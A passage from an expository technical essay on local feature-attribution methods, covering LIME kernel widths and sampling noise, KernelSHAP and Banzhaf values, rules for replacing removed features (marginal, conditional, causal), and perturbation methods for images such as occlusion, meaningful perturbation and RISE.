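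LIME's default width does not make the fit very local. A new instance that shares no bin with x still gets about half the weight of one that shares them all, however many features there are. With ten features, q is 26%, barely above the 25% of an unweighted fit. Garreau and von Luxburg also note that where the default width is large, one could give every sample the weight 1. At the default width, LIME measures something close to the effect of adding one feature when nothing else is known.

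They still recommend large widths, because the coefficients shrink to zero at very small ones. This seems to come from the penalty, which dominates the fit once nearly all the samples have negligible weight. Without a penalty, the formula instead approaches the drop in output when feature j alone leaves its bin, which is roughly what EXPLAIN measures.

*Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg's first study of LIME (2020), shows that LIME can miss a feature the function depends on. It applies LIME to the function 10x1 − 10x2 with ten features available. At kernel width 1, x1 and x2 get coefficients of about 11.4 and −4.1, although the function depends equally strongly on both. At width 0.53, the coefficient of x2 vanishes but that of x1 does not. This version of LIME weights samples by their actual distance from x, so narrowing the kernel moves the centre of the weighted sample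 from the training mean towards x. When that centre reaches the midpoint of x's bin for a feature, the weighted samples inside the bin have the same average value as those outside, and the feature seems to have no effect.

The default software only counts how many bins differ. The later paper shows that, under this rule, the width does not affect the coefficients of a linear model, so the software cannot lose a feature because of the width, although it can still lose one because of the number of bins.

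Sources disagree on the default width. The first paper gives it as 0.75d, the later one as √(0.75d), and the software's documentation as 0.75√d. For ten features these are 7.5, 2.7 and 2.4, all wide enough for the points above to hold. Gruber and Kopper, in their textbook chapter *Introduction to Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)*, call the choice of neighbourhood and of sampling strategy arbitrary, and conclude that one can hardly trust explanations that depend heavily on them. A user can check how much the explanation of a given instance depends on the width by refitting at several widths, which needs no new model calls because only the weights change.

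### Why repeated runs differ

LIME draws new random samples on every run, so explaining the same instance twice gives two sets of coefficients. Ribeiro and colleagues call the method fairly robust to this noise because of the weights. The size of the noise is easy to estimate for a wide kernel. Of 5,000 samples, about 1,250 share x's bin for a given feature and 3,750 do not. If the surrogate's errors have a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error of the coefficient is

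0.2 × √(1/1250 + 1/3750) ≈ 0.0065

This is small compared with a coefficient of 0.3. But two features whose true coefficients differ by 0.01 will be ranked in the wrong order in about one run in seven, and users tend to look at the ranking.

Narrow kernels are much worse, because most samples then count for almost nothing. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted samples that would give about the same precision. For ten features and 5,000 samples it falls as follows:

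| Kernel width | Chance that another feature lies in x's bin | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 (default) | 26% | 4,960 |
| 1.0 | 35% | 2,830 |
| 0.75 | 45% | 750 |
| 0.5 | 71% | 3 |

A truly local explanation therefore requires more samples, and the number required rises exponentially with the number of features. *GLIME* (2023) proves a similar result for the version of LIME that switches components on and off. The number of samples that suffices for a given accuracy grows with 2^(4d), a factor of 16 for every additional feature, and with e^(4/σ²). This is an upper bound, so ordinary runs may need far fewer.

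One remedy is to make the sampling deterministic. Fixing the random seed takes no extra computation and gives identical instances identical explanations, as Honegger's identity axiom requires, but it hides the error in the coefficients without reducing it. Fitting the surrogate to existing data near x instead of random samples also removes the variation, but it requires access to the data. Gruber and Kopper also point out that the original data do not explore the feature space well enough, which is why LIME creates new instances.

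Another is to keep sampling until the ranking of the top features stops changing. In the example above, 20,000 samples cut the chance of a wrong order from one in seven to about one in 65. For two features that differ by 0.001, the same reliability would take two million samples. The order of exactly tied features never settles, so a stopping rule needs a limit on the number of samples.

A Bayesian fit gives an interval for each coefficient instead of trying to remove the variation. It needs few or no additional model calls, since a ridge penalty already amounts to a prior belief that the coefficients lie near zero. The drawbacks are that someone has to choose the prior and that overlapping intervals may leave the user without a ranking. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey, lists many variants, including G-LIME, which uses global priors. The intervals from a Bayesian fit cover only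 the sampling error, so in the crop example, a run with enough samples would put a narrow interval around −0.4 at one width and around +1.6 at another.

### KernelSHAP and Banzhaf values

Lundberg and Lee asked which weights would make LIME's regression return Shapley values. KernelSHAP, their answer, drops the penalty and gives a perturbed input with k of the d features present the weight

(d − 1) / ( C(d, k) · k · (d − k) )

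where C(d, k) is the number of sets of k features. With ten features, an input with one feature present gets 0.1, one with five gets 0.0014, and one with nine gets 0.1 again. When k is 0 or d the formula divides by zero. The weight there is infinite, which forces the surrogate to match v exactly with no features and with all of them, and that is efficiency.

Game theorists already knew that the Shapley value can be obtained by solving a minimisation problem. Van Batenburg (2025) considers Lundberg and Lee's proof of their version of this result incomplete and gives a full proof in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*.

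The function "x1 OR x2 OR x3" outputs 1 for every input except (0, 0, 0). A linear surrogate can be fitted to explain its output at (1, 1, 1), with 0 as the value of a missing feature. If all eight inputs get equal weight, the surrogate's slope for x1 is the average output with x1 present minus the average without it, which is 1 − 3/4 = 1/4. With Shapley weights, the surrogate must equal 0 at (0, 0, 0) and 1 at (1, 1, 1), so its three slopes sum to 1. The features are interchangeable, so each slope is 1/3.

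| Features present | Model output | Equal-weight fit | Shapley-weight fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 3/4 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 1 | 5/4 | 1 |

Only the second set of slopes sums to the prediction of 1; the first sums to 3/4. But the equal-weight surrogate is closer to the model overall. Its squared errors over the eight inputs add up to 0.5, against 1.67 for the other. With three features, all the inputs between the two extremes have the same Shapley weight (1/3), so the surrogates differ only because the two extremes have infinite weight in the Shapley fit.

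The equal-weight slope for a feature is its Banzhaf value, the average of its marginal contributions over all sets of the other features, with each set weighted equally. In the example, x1 changes the output only when both other features are absent, which is one of the four possible sets. The Shapley value instead averages over the orders in which features can be added, and x1 comes first in a third of them.

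The same OR function shows how the various attributions are related. If each of the other two features is independently present with probability q, x1 changes the output with probability (1 − q)².

| Presence of each other feature | Attribution to x1 | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | Adding one feature to the empty set |
| Half the time | 1/4 | Banzhaf value; LIME with a very wide kernel |
| Almost always | Almost 0 | LIME with a very narrow kernel |
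| Always | 0 | Removing one feature from the full set |
| Averaged over all q from 0 to 1 | 1/3 | Shapley value |

The LIME rows assume that, before weighting, each feature is equally likely to be present or absent. The Shapley value averages over random feature orders, which can be produced by giving each feature a random arrival time between 0 and 1. When a feature arrives at time q, each other feature is already present with probability q, so the Shapley value averages over all q and requires no choice of kernel width. A narrower kernel brings LIME closer to EXPLAIN, including EXPLAIN's failure on OR.

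*An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), an early presentation of SHAP, reports that Shapley weights and LIME's exponential kernel divide non-linear effects quite differently among the features. It also argues for regression on practical grounds, since every model call helps to estimate all the attributions. On two decision trees, regression estimated Shapley values much more accurately than averaging over sampled orders did. *Kernel Banzhaf* (2024) takes the same approach to Banzhaf values, which are the exact solution to a regression problem. It proves that the error can be bounded using a number of evaluations of v proportional to d log d, and its method outperformed earlier sampling methods on eight datasets.

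### One family of fits, many neighbourhoods

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) generalise this comparison in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* They show that eight methods all fit a linear model to f over some distribution of perturbed inputs, which they call a neighbourhood, and that the methods differ only in the neighbourhood and the measure of error. LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion switch features on and off. C-LIME, a variant of LIME, adds continuous random noise to x instead, and so does SmoothGrad, which averages the model's gradient over noisy copies of x. Shrinking the noise to zero gives a sixth method, the plain gradient. The other two, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input, scale x towards zero.

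Some of these fits are called local but are not. KernelSHAP gives an input with only one feature present the same weight as an input with only one feature missing, although the first is nearly as far from x as possible. Occlusion fits d coefficients to d differences, so it reproduces those differences exactly.

Han and colleagues use this framework to derive what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. For any surrogate that fits f well over one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood where its largest error is at least d(f, G), the worst-case error of the best surrogate in the class G over the whole input space. In the proof, the second neighbourhood consists of the inputs along a line from x to the input where the surrogate's error is largest.

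The theorem is correct but doesn't rule out much. In effect, it shows that a straight line cannot follow a curve everywhere. The bad neighbourhood may consist of inputs that nobody would submit. The theorem does not imply that two sensible neighbourhoods will give different explanations, though in practice they often do. Sarpong and Commey report that Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction.

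Han and colleagues tested their account on a life-expectancy dataset with 20 features and a home-credit dataset with 24. For 100 test instances from each, they perturbed the features that an explanation ranked lowest and measured how much the prediction changed. If the explanation is good, the prediction should change little. When they set the features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion and the two scaling methods did best. When they added random noise, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best. The methods did best on the kind of perturbation they were fitted to, which the framework nearly guarantees. The result matters more for people who run benchmarks, since the choice of perturbation can determine which method scores best.

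Han and colleagues propose choosing between methods by model recovery, the principle that a method should return the model being explained, f, if f is simple enough to belong to the surrogate's class. For a linear model with continuous features, SmoothGrad, C-LIME and the plain gradient return the model's weights w. LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion return each weight multiplied by the feature's value. They therefore recommend the first group for continuous data and the second for binary data.

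This recommendation is weaker than it looks. In the house-price model, the first group returns €2,000 per square metre. For a house of 99 m², the second returns €198,000 if a missing floor area counts as zero. The first number is what one more square metre would cost a buyer, and the second is how much of the price is due to floor area. Both describe the model perfectly. Han and colleagues note that a small change to the measure of error would make the second group return the weights as well. Their analysis of LIME also leaves out the bins, so it does not describe LIME's default software for tabular data, which returns −€33,000 for the same house.

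A better argument against on/off perturbations is that they can miss how the output varies with a continuous feature. If f(x) = sin(x) and x = π, the output is 0 both at x and at the baseline of 0, so removing the feature changes nothing, although the function varies in between. A gradient explanation can instead miss a difference from the baseline. At x = π/2, the output is 1 but the gradient is 0, so the explanation assigns no importance to the only feature.

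The advice that remains is to choose the neighbourhood before the method. Someone who wants to know what would have happened if a blood pressure reading had been slightly different needs small continuous changes around x. Finding out what the model would have predicted without the reading requires removing it and deciding how much of the other information to keep. Han and colleagues leave that choice to the context.

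Even for an agreed neighbourhood, the coefficients alone are weak evidence of how f behaves. A surrogate fitted to the linear function 1/2 + (x1 + x2 + x3)/4 has the same three equal slopes as one fitted to the three-feature OR, though the two functions behave quite differently. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues that we can conclude nothing about the model from a single explanation of this kind unless we also know that the model is simple or that the explanation is stable nearby. As a partial remedy, Ribeiro and colleagues suggest reporting how well the surrogate fits the perturbed samples. The surrogate accounts for all of the variation in the linear function's output, but only 43% of the variation in the OR's.

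## What should replace a feature that is removed?

To compute v(S), the model's output when only the features in S are known, the analyst has to supply a value for each of the remaining features, which we can call R. There are three common rules for choosing these values:

| Rule | v(S) | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline removal | f(xS, bR), for one fixed reference input b | How does this case differ from one particular reference case? |
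| Marginal removal | E[ f(xS, XR) ] | What would the model output on average if we entered these values and took the rest from other cases? |
| Conditional removal | E[ f(xS, XR) given XS = xS ] | What output should we expect if we knew only these values about the case? |

To compute v(temperature) for an influenza patient with a temperature of 39.5 °C, the analyst keeps the temperature and fills in the other values. Baseline removal takes them from one fixed patient, perhaps a healthy one with no cough. Marginal removal takes them from patients picked at random, most of whom have no fever. Conditional removal takes them from patients who also have a temperature of about 39.5 °C, many of whom cough.

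Researchers also call marginal removal "interventional" or "off-manifold", and conditional removal "observational" or "on-manifold". The manifold is the region of the input space where real cases lie. Sarpong and Commey note that the two rules agree if the features are independent of each other. For a linear model, baseline removal agrees with marginal removal if the baseline is the average case.

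### A feature that the model ignores

Let a model return x1 and ignore x2. Both features have a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), their correlation is 0.8, and the instance is (1, 1). The expected output is 0 when neither feature is known and 1 as soon as x1 is known. The two rules differ only in v(x2). Marginal removal averages x1 over all cases, which gives 0. Conditional removal averages it over cases with x2 = 1, and in those cases x1 is 0.8 on average. The Shapley value averages over the two orders in which the features can be added:

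| Order | Marginal: x1 | Marginal: x2 | Conditional: x1 | Conditional: x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 first | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| x2 first | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Shapley value | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Conditional removal gives 40% of the credit to a feature the model never uses. At the instance (1, −1), the conditional attributions are 1.4 for x1 and −0.4 for x2. Someone who learns x2 first expects an output of −0.8, then raises that estimate by 1.8 after learning x1.

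Conditional attributions also depend on which features the analyst lists. If x2 is not on the list, x1 gets the full 1. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, show the same effect in American health survey data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. They then added body mass index, which the model had no access to, to the list of features to be explained. It received credit under conditional removal, and the other features received less, while under marginal removal it received zero.

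### Features that equal the baseline

Baseline removal requires the least computation of any removal rule, because each v(S) takes a single call to the model. Its main weakness is that a feature whose value equals the baseline always gets an attribution of zero, because removing it leaves the input, and therefore v, unchanged.

Suppose a model predicts a 5% risk of default, plus 10 percentage points for every missed payment. For an applicant who has never missed a payment, it predicts 5%. If the baseline is also zero missed payments, that feature gets an attribution of zero, although the clean record is the reason for the low estimate. If the baseline is two missed payments, the attribution is −20 percentage points.

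Using the average as the baseline doesn't fully solve this, because a feature at its average value always gets an attribution of 0. That is reasonable for a linear model, where the size of an average-sized house contributes nothing to the difference between its price and the average price. But suppose a model returns x², where x has a standard normal distribution. At x = 0 the output is 0, the lowest possible, while the average output is 1. A baseline of 0 gives x an attribution of 0, whereas marginal removal gives it −1.

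### Should an ignored feature get zero?

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, hold that a feature the model ignores must get an attribution of zero, and that marginal removal is therefore the right rule. They criticize the theory behind SHAP, in which Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as a conditional expectation. Lundberg and Lee compute the marginal average instead because it is easier, and justify it as an approximation that holds when the features are independent. Janzing and colleagues think v(S) should have been defined as the marginal average. They worry that other researchers will mistakenly try to improve the software by making it closer to the conditional expectation.

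They distinguish a property of the patient, such as actual body temperature, from the number typed into the program. Typing in a different temperature doesn't change the patient's cough or any other number in the record. If we set the inputs in S and leave the others alone, the others keep their ordinary joint distribution, so the expected output is exactly the marginal v(S). To reach this result, we only need to know that the program's inputs cause its output, not how fever and coughing affect each other in the world.

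Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, argue instead that v(S) should be the best available guess at the prediction f(x) for someone who knows only the features in S. Under squared error, the best guess is the conditional expectation of f(x) given those features. Covert and colleagues make the related argument that conditional removal is the only rule consistent with the standard axioms of probability. A consistent guess made with partial information should equal the average of the guesses one would make after learning one more fact. In the example, someone who knows that x2 = 1 and is about to learn x1 expects their next guess to be 0.8 on average, so guessing 0 now would be inconsistent.

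The two arguments are about different quantities, so I don't think either refutes the other. Janzing and colleagues treat v(S) as the output of a device whose inputs we set, and coherence requirements on beliefs don't apply to such an output. Aas and colleagues treat v(S) as the belief of an observer with partial information, who learns something from x2 whether or not the model uses it.

The experiments on each side define the true attribution in a way that favors that side's method. Janzing and colleagues test the rules on linear models and define the true attribution as the feature's coefficient times its distance from the mean. Marginal removal gives exactly that formula, so the test was almost certain to favor it. Aas and colleagues take the conditional Shapley values as the truth. In their test with a linear model and three normally distributed features, all of their conditional estimators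 come closer to those values than marginal removal does once the correlation exceeds 0.05.

The choice can matter a great deal on real data. Aas and colleagues explained a model that predicts mortgage default from 28 features of customers' bank accounts, such as the average balance and the number of transactions. They sorted the features into 12 groups by how strongly they were correlated and summed the attributions within each group. For one customer, the same group raised the predicted risk most under conditional removal and lowered it most under marginal removal.

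Grouping features can, in principle, remove the conflict. If the groups are independent of each other and the analyst removes or keeps each group as a whole, the two rules give the same v. In the two-feature example, the pair would get 1. However, Aas and colleagues compute attributions for individual features and only then add them up, and real groups are rarely fully independent.

### Unrealistic inputs

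The main objection to marginal removal is that it evaluates the model on cases that could not occur. In the example with a correlation of 0.8, x1 and x2 differ by less than 1.24 in 95% of real cases. If we pair the x1 of one case with the x2 of another, they differ by more than 1.24 in 38% of pairs. With dozens of correlated features, nearly every input assembled this way may be unrealistic.

The unrealistic inputs that marginal removal can create do little harm with a linear model, which follows the same formula everywhere, but training puts few constraints on a neural network's outputs far from the data. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, call this a garbage-in-garbage-out problem and consider it the clearest reason to avoid marginal removal. More generally, explanations that rely on unrealistic inputs can misdescribe any model that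 behaves differently on those inputs than on real ones.

Frye and colleagues also report an experiment on artificial data in which the right explanation is known. Each of 10,000 cases has 20 features. In a normal case, all 20 are noisy readings of the same hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the 1% of cases that are outliers, the first five features are readings of the opposite value. An outlier detector classified every case correctly. They counted an explanation of an outlier as wrong unless the first five features received the five largest attributions. Under marginal removal, a quarter of the explanations were wrong at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest. Conditional removal produced far fewer wrong explanations at every noise level.

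The seventh feature, for example, plays no part in making the case unusual, but it can still get credit for doing so. The analyst keeps only that feature and takes the other 19 from a random case, which has the opposite hidden value half of the time. When it does, the seventh feature doesn't match the other 19, so the detector reports an outlier and the seventh feature gets the credit.

The detector seems to work correctly here, although Frye and colleagues blame uncontrolled behaviour of the model outside the data. An input in which one feature contradicts 19 others is an outlier. The marginal attributions correctly describe how the detector responds to such mixtures, but they don't explain why this case is unusual, which is what a user of an outlier detector wants to know.

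Unrealistic combinations can also distort summaries over a whole dataset. In another of their artificial examples, the two features can be read as disease severity and treatment intensity, and the outcome as death. Severe cases get more intensive treatment, so treatment and death go together in the data, although at a given severity treatment slightly lowers the risk. A decision tree learns this correctly. The average attribution to treatment, computed for the true outcomes, should be treatment's share of the model's accuracy. It is positive under conditional removal but negative under marginal removal, as though the model would do better without the feature. This happens because marginal removal gives too much weight to rare combinations, such as mild disease with intensive treatment.

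### Explaining the model or the data

Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between marginal and conditional attributions depends on whether the user wants to understand the model or the data. They describe marginal attributions as "true to the model" and conditional ones as "true to the data".

Their example of a case where the explanation should describe the model is a bank that refuses a loan. The applicant wants to know which features affected the model's decision, so crediting a feature the model does not use would be misleading. They trained a logistic regression on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, and ranked each applicant's features by attribution. They then replaced as many as ten features with their average values, in ranked order. The predicted log odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking.

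This result was guaranteed, because in a model that is linear in the log odds, the marginal attribution is exactly the amount by which the log odds fall when the feature moves to its average. The experiment still shows a problem with the conditional ranking, which can lead an applicant to change something that has no effect on the decision. But the experiment changes one input at a time, and a real applicant who raises their income will probably change other features too.

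Their example for the data uses real measurements of gene activity in leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depends on 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a lasso, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. The choice can be close to arbitrary, so marginal attributions miss relevant genes that the lasso happened to drop. Conditional attributions spread the credit over the group and recovered more of the 40 genes at every length of the ranked list.

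Chen and colleagues point out a faster solution, which is to fit an elastic net, a regression that spreads its coefficients over correlated features. With marginal attributions, the elastic net recovered more genes than the lasso did, and about as many as the lasso with conditional attributions. Fitting it took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours. A researcher who is interested in the data can therefore change the model rather than the removal rule. Both approaches give credit to genes that are only correlated with a causal one, so the result is a list of candidates for further tests.

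Frye and colleagues support conditional removal in general, but one of their results fits this division. If a model outputs the true probability of the outcome given all the features, then the conditional v(S) is the true probability of the outcome given the features in S. This value contains nothing specific to the model, so the attributions describe how informative each feature is.

They checked this on survey data about drug use, with a random forest that predicts from ten yes-or-no features whether someone has taken LSD. They also trained a separate forest for each of the 1,024 sets of features and measured how much accuracy each feature added. The results agreed with the original forest's conditional attributions, averaged over the dataset. TreeSHAP's results were closer to the marginal attributions. The version of TreeSHAP that weights its averages by the shares of training cases accounts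 for little of the dependence between features, though it can look like a form of conditional removal.

For most disputes about a particular decision, I find the marginal rule easier to defend, and Chen and colleagues also say that being true to the model is the best choice for most applications. The exception is a question like the one about outliers, where the user cares how the features relate to each other. Conditional attributions can also reveal that a model's output tracks a sensitive feature its developers left out, as with body mass index above, but a simpler way to check this is to measure the correlation between the output and the feature.

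### Estimating the conditional average

Marginal removal requires only rows from a dataset, but conditional removal requires the distribution of the missing features given the known ones, for every set S of known features. With 10 features, 1,022 of these sets leave out some features but not all, and the data rarely contain many cases that match x on the known features.

In *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values*, Olsen, Glad and colleagues (2023) divide the estimators into two groups. Monte Carlo methods draw values for the missing features from an estimated distribution and average the model's outputs. Regression methods predict f(x) directly from the known features.

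The simplest Monte Carlo method assumes that the features have a joint normal distribution. The missing features then have the conditional mean

μR + ΣRS ΣSS⁻¹ (xS − μS)

where μ holds the means and Σ the variances and covariances. In the two-feature example this is 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. A Gaussian copula relaxes the assumption. It keeps each feature's own distribution and uses the normal formula only for the dependence between them.

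A third method assumes no particular distribution and averages over training rows that resemble x on the known features, with more weight on closer rows. Similar rows quickly become scarce as the number of known features grows. With 2,000 rows and independent features, if a row counts as similar when it falls in the same tenth of the range as x on each known feature, about 200 rows qualify with one known feature, 20 with two and 2 with three. A looser standard includes more rows but ignores more of the dependence between features, until the method becomes marginal removal.

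Aas and colleagues therefore average over similar rows when up to three features are known, and use the normal formula otherwise. They compared the methods on ten dependent features with skewed distributions, using an ensemble of decision trees as the model. The table gives the average distance from the true conditional Shapley values:

| Method | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Marginal removal | 1.182 |
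| TreeSHAP | 1.181 |
| Gaussian copula | 0.526 |
| Normal distribution | 0.377 |
| Similar rows | 0.307 |
| Similar rows, then normal distribution | 0.199 |

The combined method cuts the error to a sixth. The large error for marginal removal counts against it only if one wants conditional attributions.

Regression methods use the fact that the conditional expectation is the prediction with the smallest squared error. One can train a separate regression for each set S, or a single surrogate that takes any set of known features and a special marker for each missing one. The surrogate is trained on the model's outputs for real cases, so this method never runs the model on an artificial input. Monte Carlo methods run the model on artificial inputs that are only as realistic as the estimated distribution.

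Frye and colleagues compared a surrogate of this kind with a generative model, a neural network that learns to fill in missing features. They measured how well each estimate of v(S) predicts f(x). They could compute this error without knowing the true v, but it cannot reach zero because the known features don't determine the prediction. In the drug survey, which has few enough combinations to count directly, the lowest possible error was 0.0436. The surrogate reached 0.0441, the generative model 0.0536 and marginal removal 0.0634. The excess over the minimum is the mean squared error in v, so the estimates were typically off by about 2, 10 and 14 percentage points. The surrogate also needed roughly a tenth as many calls to the model. But each new model requires a new surrogate, while one generative model works for every model that uses the same data.

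Olsen and colleagues recommend assuming a specific distribution if one knows it almost exactly, and otherwise using a generative model or a regression similar in form to the model being explained. Regressions are often slow to train but explain each case quickly, while the reverse holds for Monte Carlo methods. Software packages now offer both kinds of method, including the R and Python package presented in *shapr* (2025).

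More recently, researchers have tried to avoid the training. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses TabPFN, a neural network pre-trained on synthetic tables that can make predictions for a new table without further training. With a separate regression for each set of features, TabPFN often beats the earlier methods, particularly when the model being explained is smooth. It does worse as a single surrogate, probably because its pre-training included few tables with whole columns missing. But the separate regressions don't scale to many features, since every set S needs its own.

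### Causal removal

Conditional removal treats all correlations alike, regardless of what caused them. Parafita, Garriga and colleagues (2025), in *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference*, give the example of a model that predicts an employee's salary from age, education and seniority. Education affects seniority, and age affects education. Marginal removal computes v(education) by averaging over the ages and seniority levels of all employees, which ignores the promotions that a degree brings. Conditional removal accounts for those promotions, but it also changes the age distribution to that of people with the degree, even though getting a degree has no effect on age.

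The do-Shapley value uses a different value function:

v(S) = E[ Y given do(S = s) ]

Here Y is the outcome, and do(S = s) means that someone sets the features in S to s from outside and lets the consequences follow. For example, setting an employee's education changes their seniority but not their age. Parafita and colleagues use "intervention" to mean changing the facts about the employee, whereas Janzing and colleagues use it to mean changing the numbers entered into a program, which doesn't affect the other inputs.

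Applied to the model that returns x1, the do-Shapley value depends on why the two features are correlated:

| Source of the correlation | Attribution to x1 | Attribution to x2 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 causes x2 | 1 | 0 |
| Something else causes both | 1 | 0 |
| x2 causes x1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

In the first two rows, setting x2 has no effect on x1, so the attributions are the marginal ones. In the last row, setting x2 to 1 raises x1 to 0.8 on average, so the attributions are the conditional ones. A feature that the model ignores can therefore deserve credit, but only if it affects the output through a feature that the model uses.

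Earlier proposals used less causal knowledge. Asymmetric Shapley values keep conditional removal but count only the orders in which causes come before their effects. If x2 causes x1, only one order remains, so x2 gets 0.8 and x1 gets 0.2. Causal Shapley values need only a partial causal ordering of the features. Shapley flow assigns credit to the links between features instead of the features.

The do-Shapley value requires a complete diagram of which variables cause which. The diagram and the data together must also be enough to work out the effect of fixing the values of every set of features. In the original version, each set needed its own formula and its own fitted models. Parafita and colleagues instead train one model of the whole causal system and use it to simulate every intervention. They also found a way to skip sets of features whose values follow from those of other sets, although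 the amount of computation needed for an exact calculation still grows exponentially with the number of features.

Causal removal doesn't test whether the causal diagram is right. In the two-feature example, all three diagrams fit the same data equally well, so the user needs outside knowledge to choose between attributions of 1 and 0 and attributions of 0.6 and 0.4. Causal removal also doesn't guarantee realistic inputs. Setting education to a doctorate while leaving age alone produces some 18-year-olds with doctorates, and the model has to predict their salaries.

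## How are images, text and language-model prompts perturbed?

In a table, a column means the same thing for every case, so an analyst can replace one patient's temperature with another's. But the pixel in row 100 and column 100 may show a dog's ear in one photograph and the sky in the next, so replacing it with pixels from other photographs produces coloured specks. Many image classifiers take 224 × 224 pixels, or 50,176 features, and changing one pixel hardly changes the output because its neighbours show almost the same thing. Each pixel is redundant in the same way as each half of "1 OR 1", so methods for images change whole regions at once.

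A word means more on its own than a pixel does, but the fourth word of one review doesn't correspond to the fourth word of another. Language models accept text of varying length, so an analyst can delete a word, which most models for tabular data don't allow, but the remaining words may no longer form a sentence.

### Sliding a grey square

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, asked whether a network that names the object in a photograph locates the object or just uses its surroundings. They covered part of the photograph with a grey square, recorded the probability of the correct class, and repeated this with the square at positions across the whole picture. This method, occlusion, gives the covered patch p the attribution

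f(x) − f(x with p covered)

For a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face. If the ball stayed visible, the network's top prediction became "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the lettering on the car produced the strongest response in the network's last convolutional layer, but the predicted class depended most on the wheel.

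Occlusion removes one region from the full picture, as EXPLAIN removes one column, so it can miss redundant evidence. If a photograph shows two Pomeranians, each may get an attribution near zero because the other is enough for the classification. Sarpong and Commey describe occlusion as an estimate of the Shapley value from a single set of features, unbiased if the features inside the patch are independent of those outside. This holds only if "independent" means that the model adds their effects. In the OR example, the two inputs are statistically independent, but removing one at a time does not give the Shapley value.

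The size of the patch affects the size of the highlighted region. Suppose a ball is 40 pixels wide, and the analyst plots each drop in probability at the centre of the patch. If covering any part of the ball lowers the probability, the highlighted region is as wide as the ball and the patch combined, or 69 pixels for a 29-pixel patch and 104 for a 64-pixel patch. If the probability drops only when the patch hides the whole ball, the 29-pixel patch highlights nothing and the 64-pixel patch highlights a region 24 pixels wide.

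The spacing of the patch positions determines how many model calls are needed. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) moves a 29-pixel patch three pixels at a time because centring it on every pixel would take more than 50,000 calls. The three-pixel spacing takes 66 × 66 = 4,356.

Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, varied settings of this kind on 1,735 photographs. In one example, a network gave a photograph a 53.5% probability of showing a matchstick. The highlighted area around the flame grew as the patch got larger, and LIME's map changed with the random seed. This sensitivity was not visible in the maps' average accuracy over the whole dataset, so a method can score well on a benchmark and still produce an unstable map for a particular photograph.

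### Searching for the smallest mask

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, let an optimiser find the region. A mask m gives each pixel u a number from 0 (deleted) to 1 (kept), and the search minimises

λ · Σ (1 − m(u)) + fc(x masked by m)

The sum measures how much of the picture the mask deletes, λ sets the penalty for deleting it, and fc is the model's score for class c. The solution is a small region whose removal sharply lowers the score. Fong and Vedaldi also define the reverse problem of finding the smallest region that keeps the score high. If the picture contains two Pomeranians, the first search has to delete both, while the second can keep either one. Both searches therefore handle redundancy better than a sliding patch, but they can select different regions of the same picture.

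Without further constraints, the search tends to find masks that disrupt the network instead of removing the object. In one example, the mask left a pole in place and added sharp-edged shapes to the sky. Fong and Vedaldi therefore optimise a coarse mask of 28 × 28 cells, enlarge it, and extend the objective:

λ1 · Σ (1 − m(u)) + λ2 · Σ |∇m(u)|^β + average of fc over small random shifts

The second term penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring cells, and averaging over shifts rules out masks that work only in one exact position. λ1 is set to 0.0001, so if we ignore the second term, deleting a cell improves the objective when it lowers the score by more than 0.0001. Deleting all 784 cells adds a penalty of only 0.078.

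We can test such a mask by editing the picture. A different method had highlighted the back bumper of a truck, but blurring a box around the bumper raised the score for "truck" from 0.717 to 0.850. For a picture labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask covered a spoon rather than the jar of sauce, and blurring confirmed that the spoon mattered more. Fong and Vedaldi suggest that the training pictures for this class contain more spoons than jars.

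They call the method model-agnostic, but each of its 300 steps uses the gradient of the score, so an analyst who can only submit inputs and read outputs cannot run it in this form. Bansal and colleagues also found that the method's maps change with the blur radius and the number of steps.

### Averaging over random masks

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, use only the model's outputs. Their method repeats four steps:

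1. Fill a 7 × 7 grid with 0s and 1s at random, with equal probability.
2. Enlarge the grid to 256 × 256 pixels by interpolation, which gives the mask soft edges.
3. Crop a randomly placed area of 224 × 224 pixels.
4. Multiply the picture by this mask, which darkens the removed regions, and record the score for the class.

After N masks M1 to MN, the attribution of pixel u is

(1 / (N · E[M(u)])) · Σ f(x masked by Mi) · Mi(u)

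where E[M(u)] is the average value of the mask, here 1/2. Without the interpolation, as Covert and colleagues point out, this is simply the mean score of the masked pictures that show the pixel. Suppose the score is 0.8 whenever one particular cell of the grid is visible and 0 otherwise. That cell gets 0.8 and every other cell gets 0.4, the average over all masks, so only differences within the map are informative.

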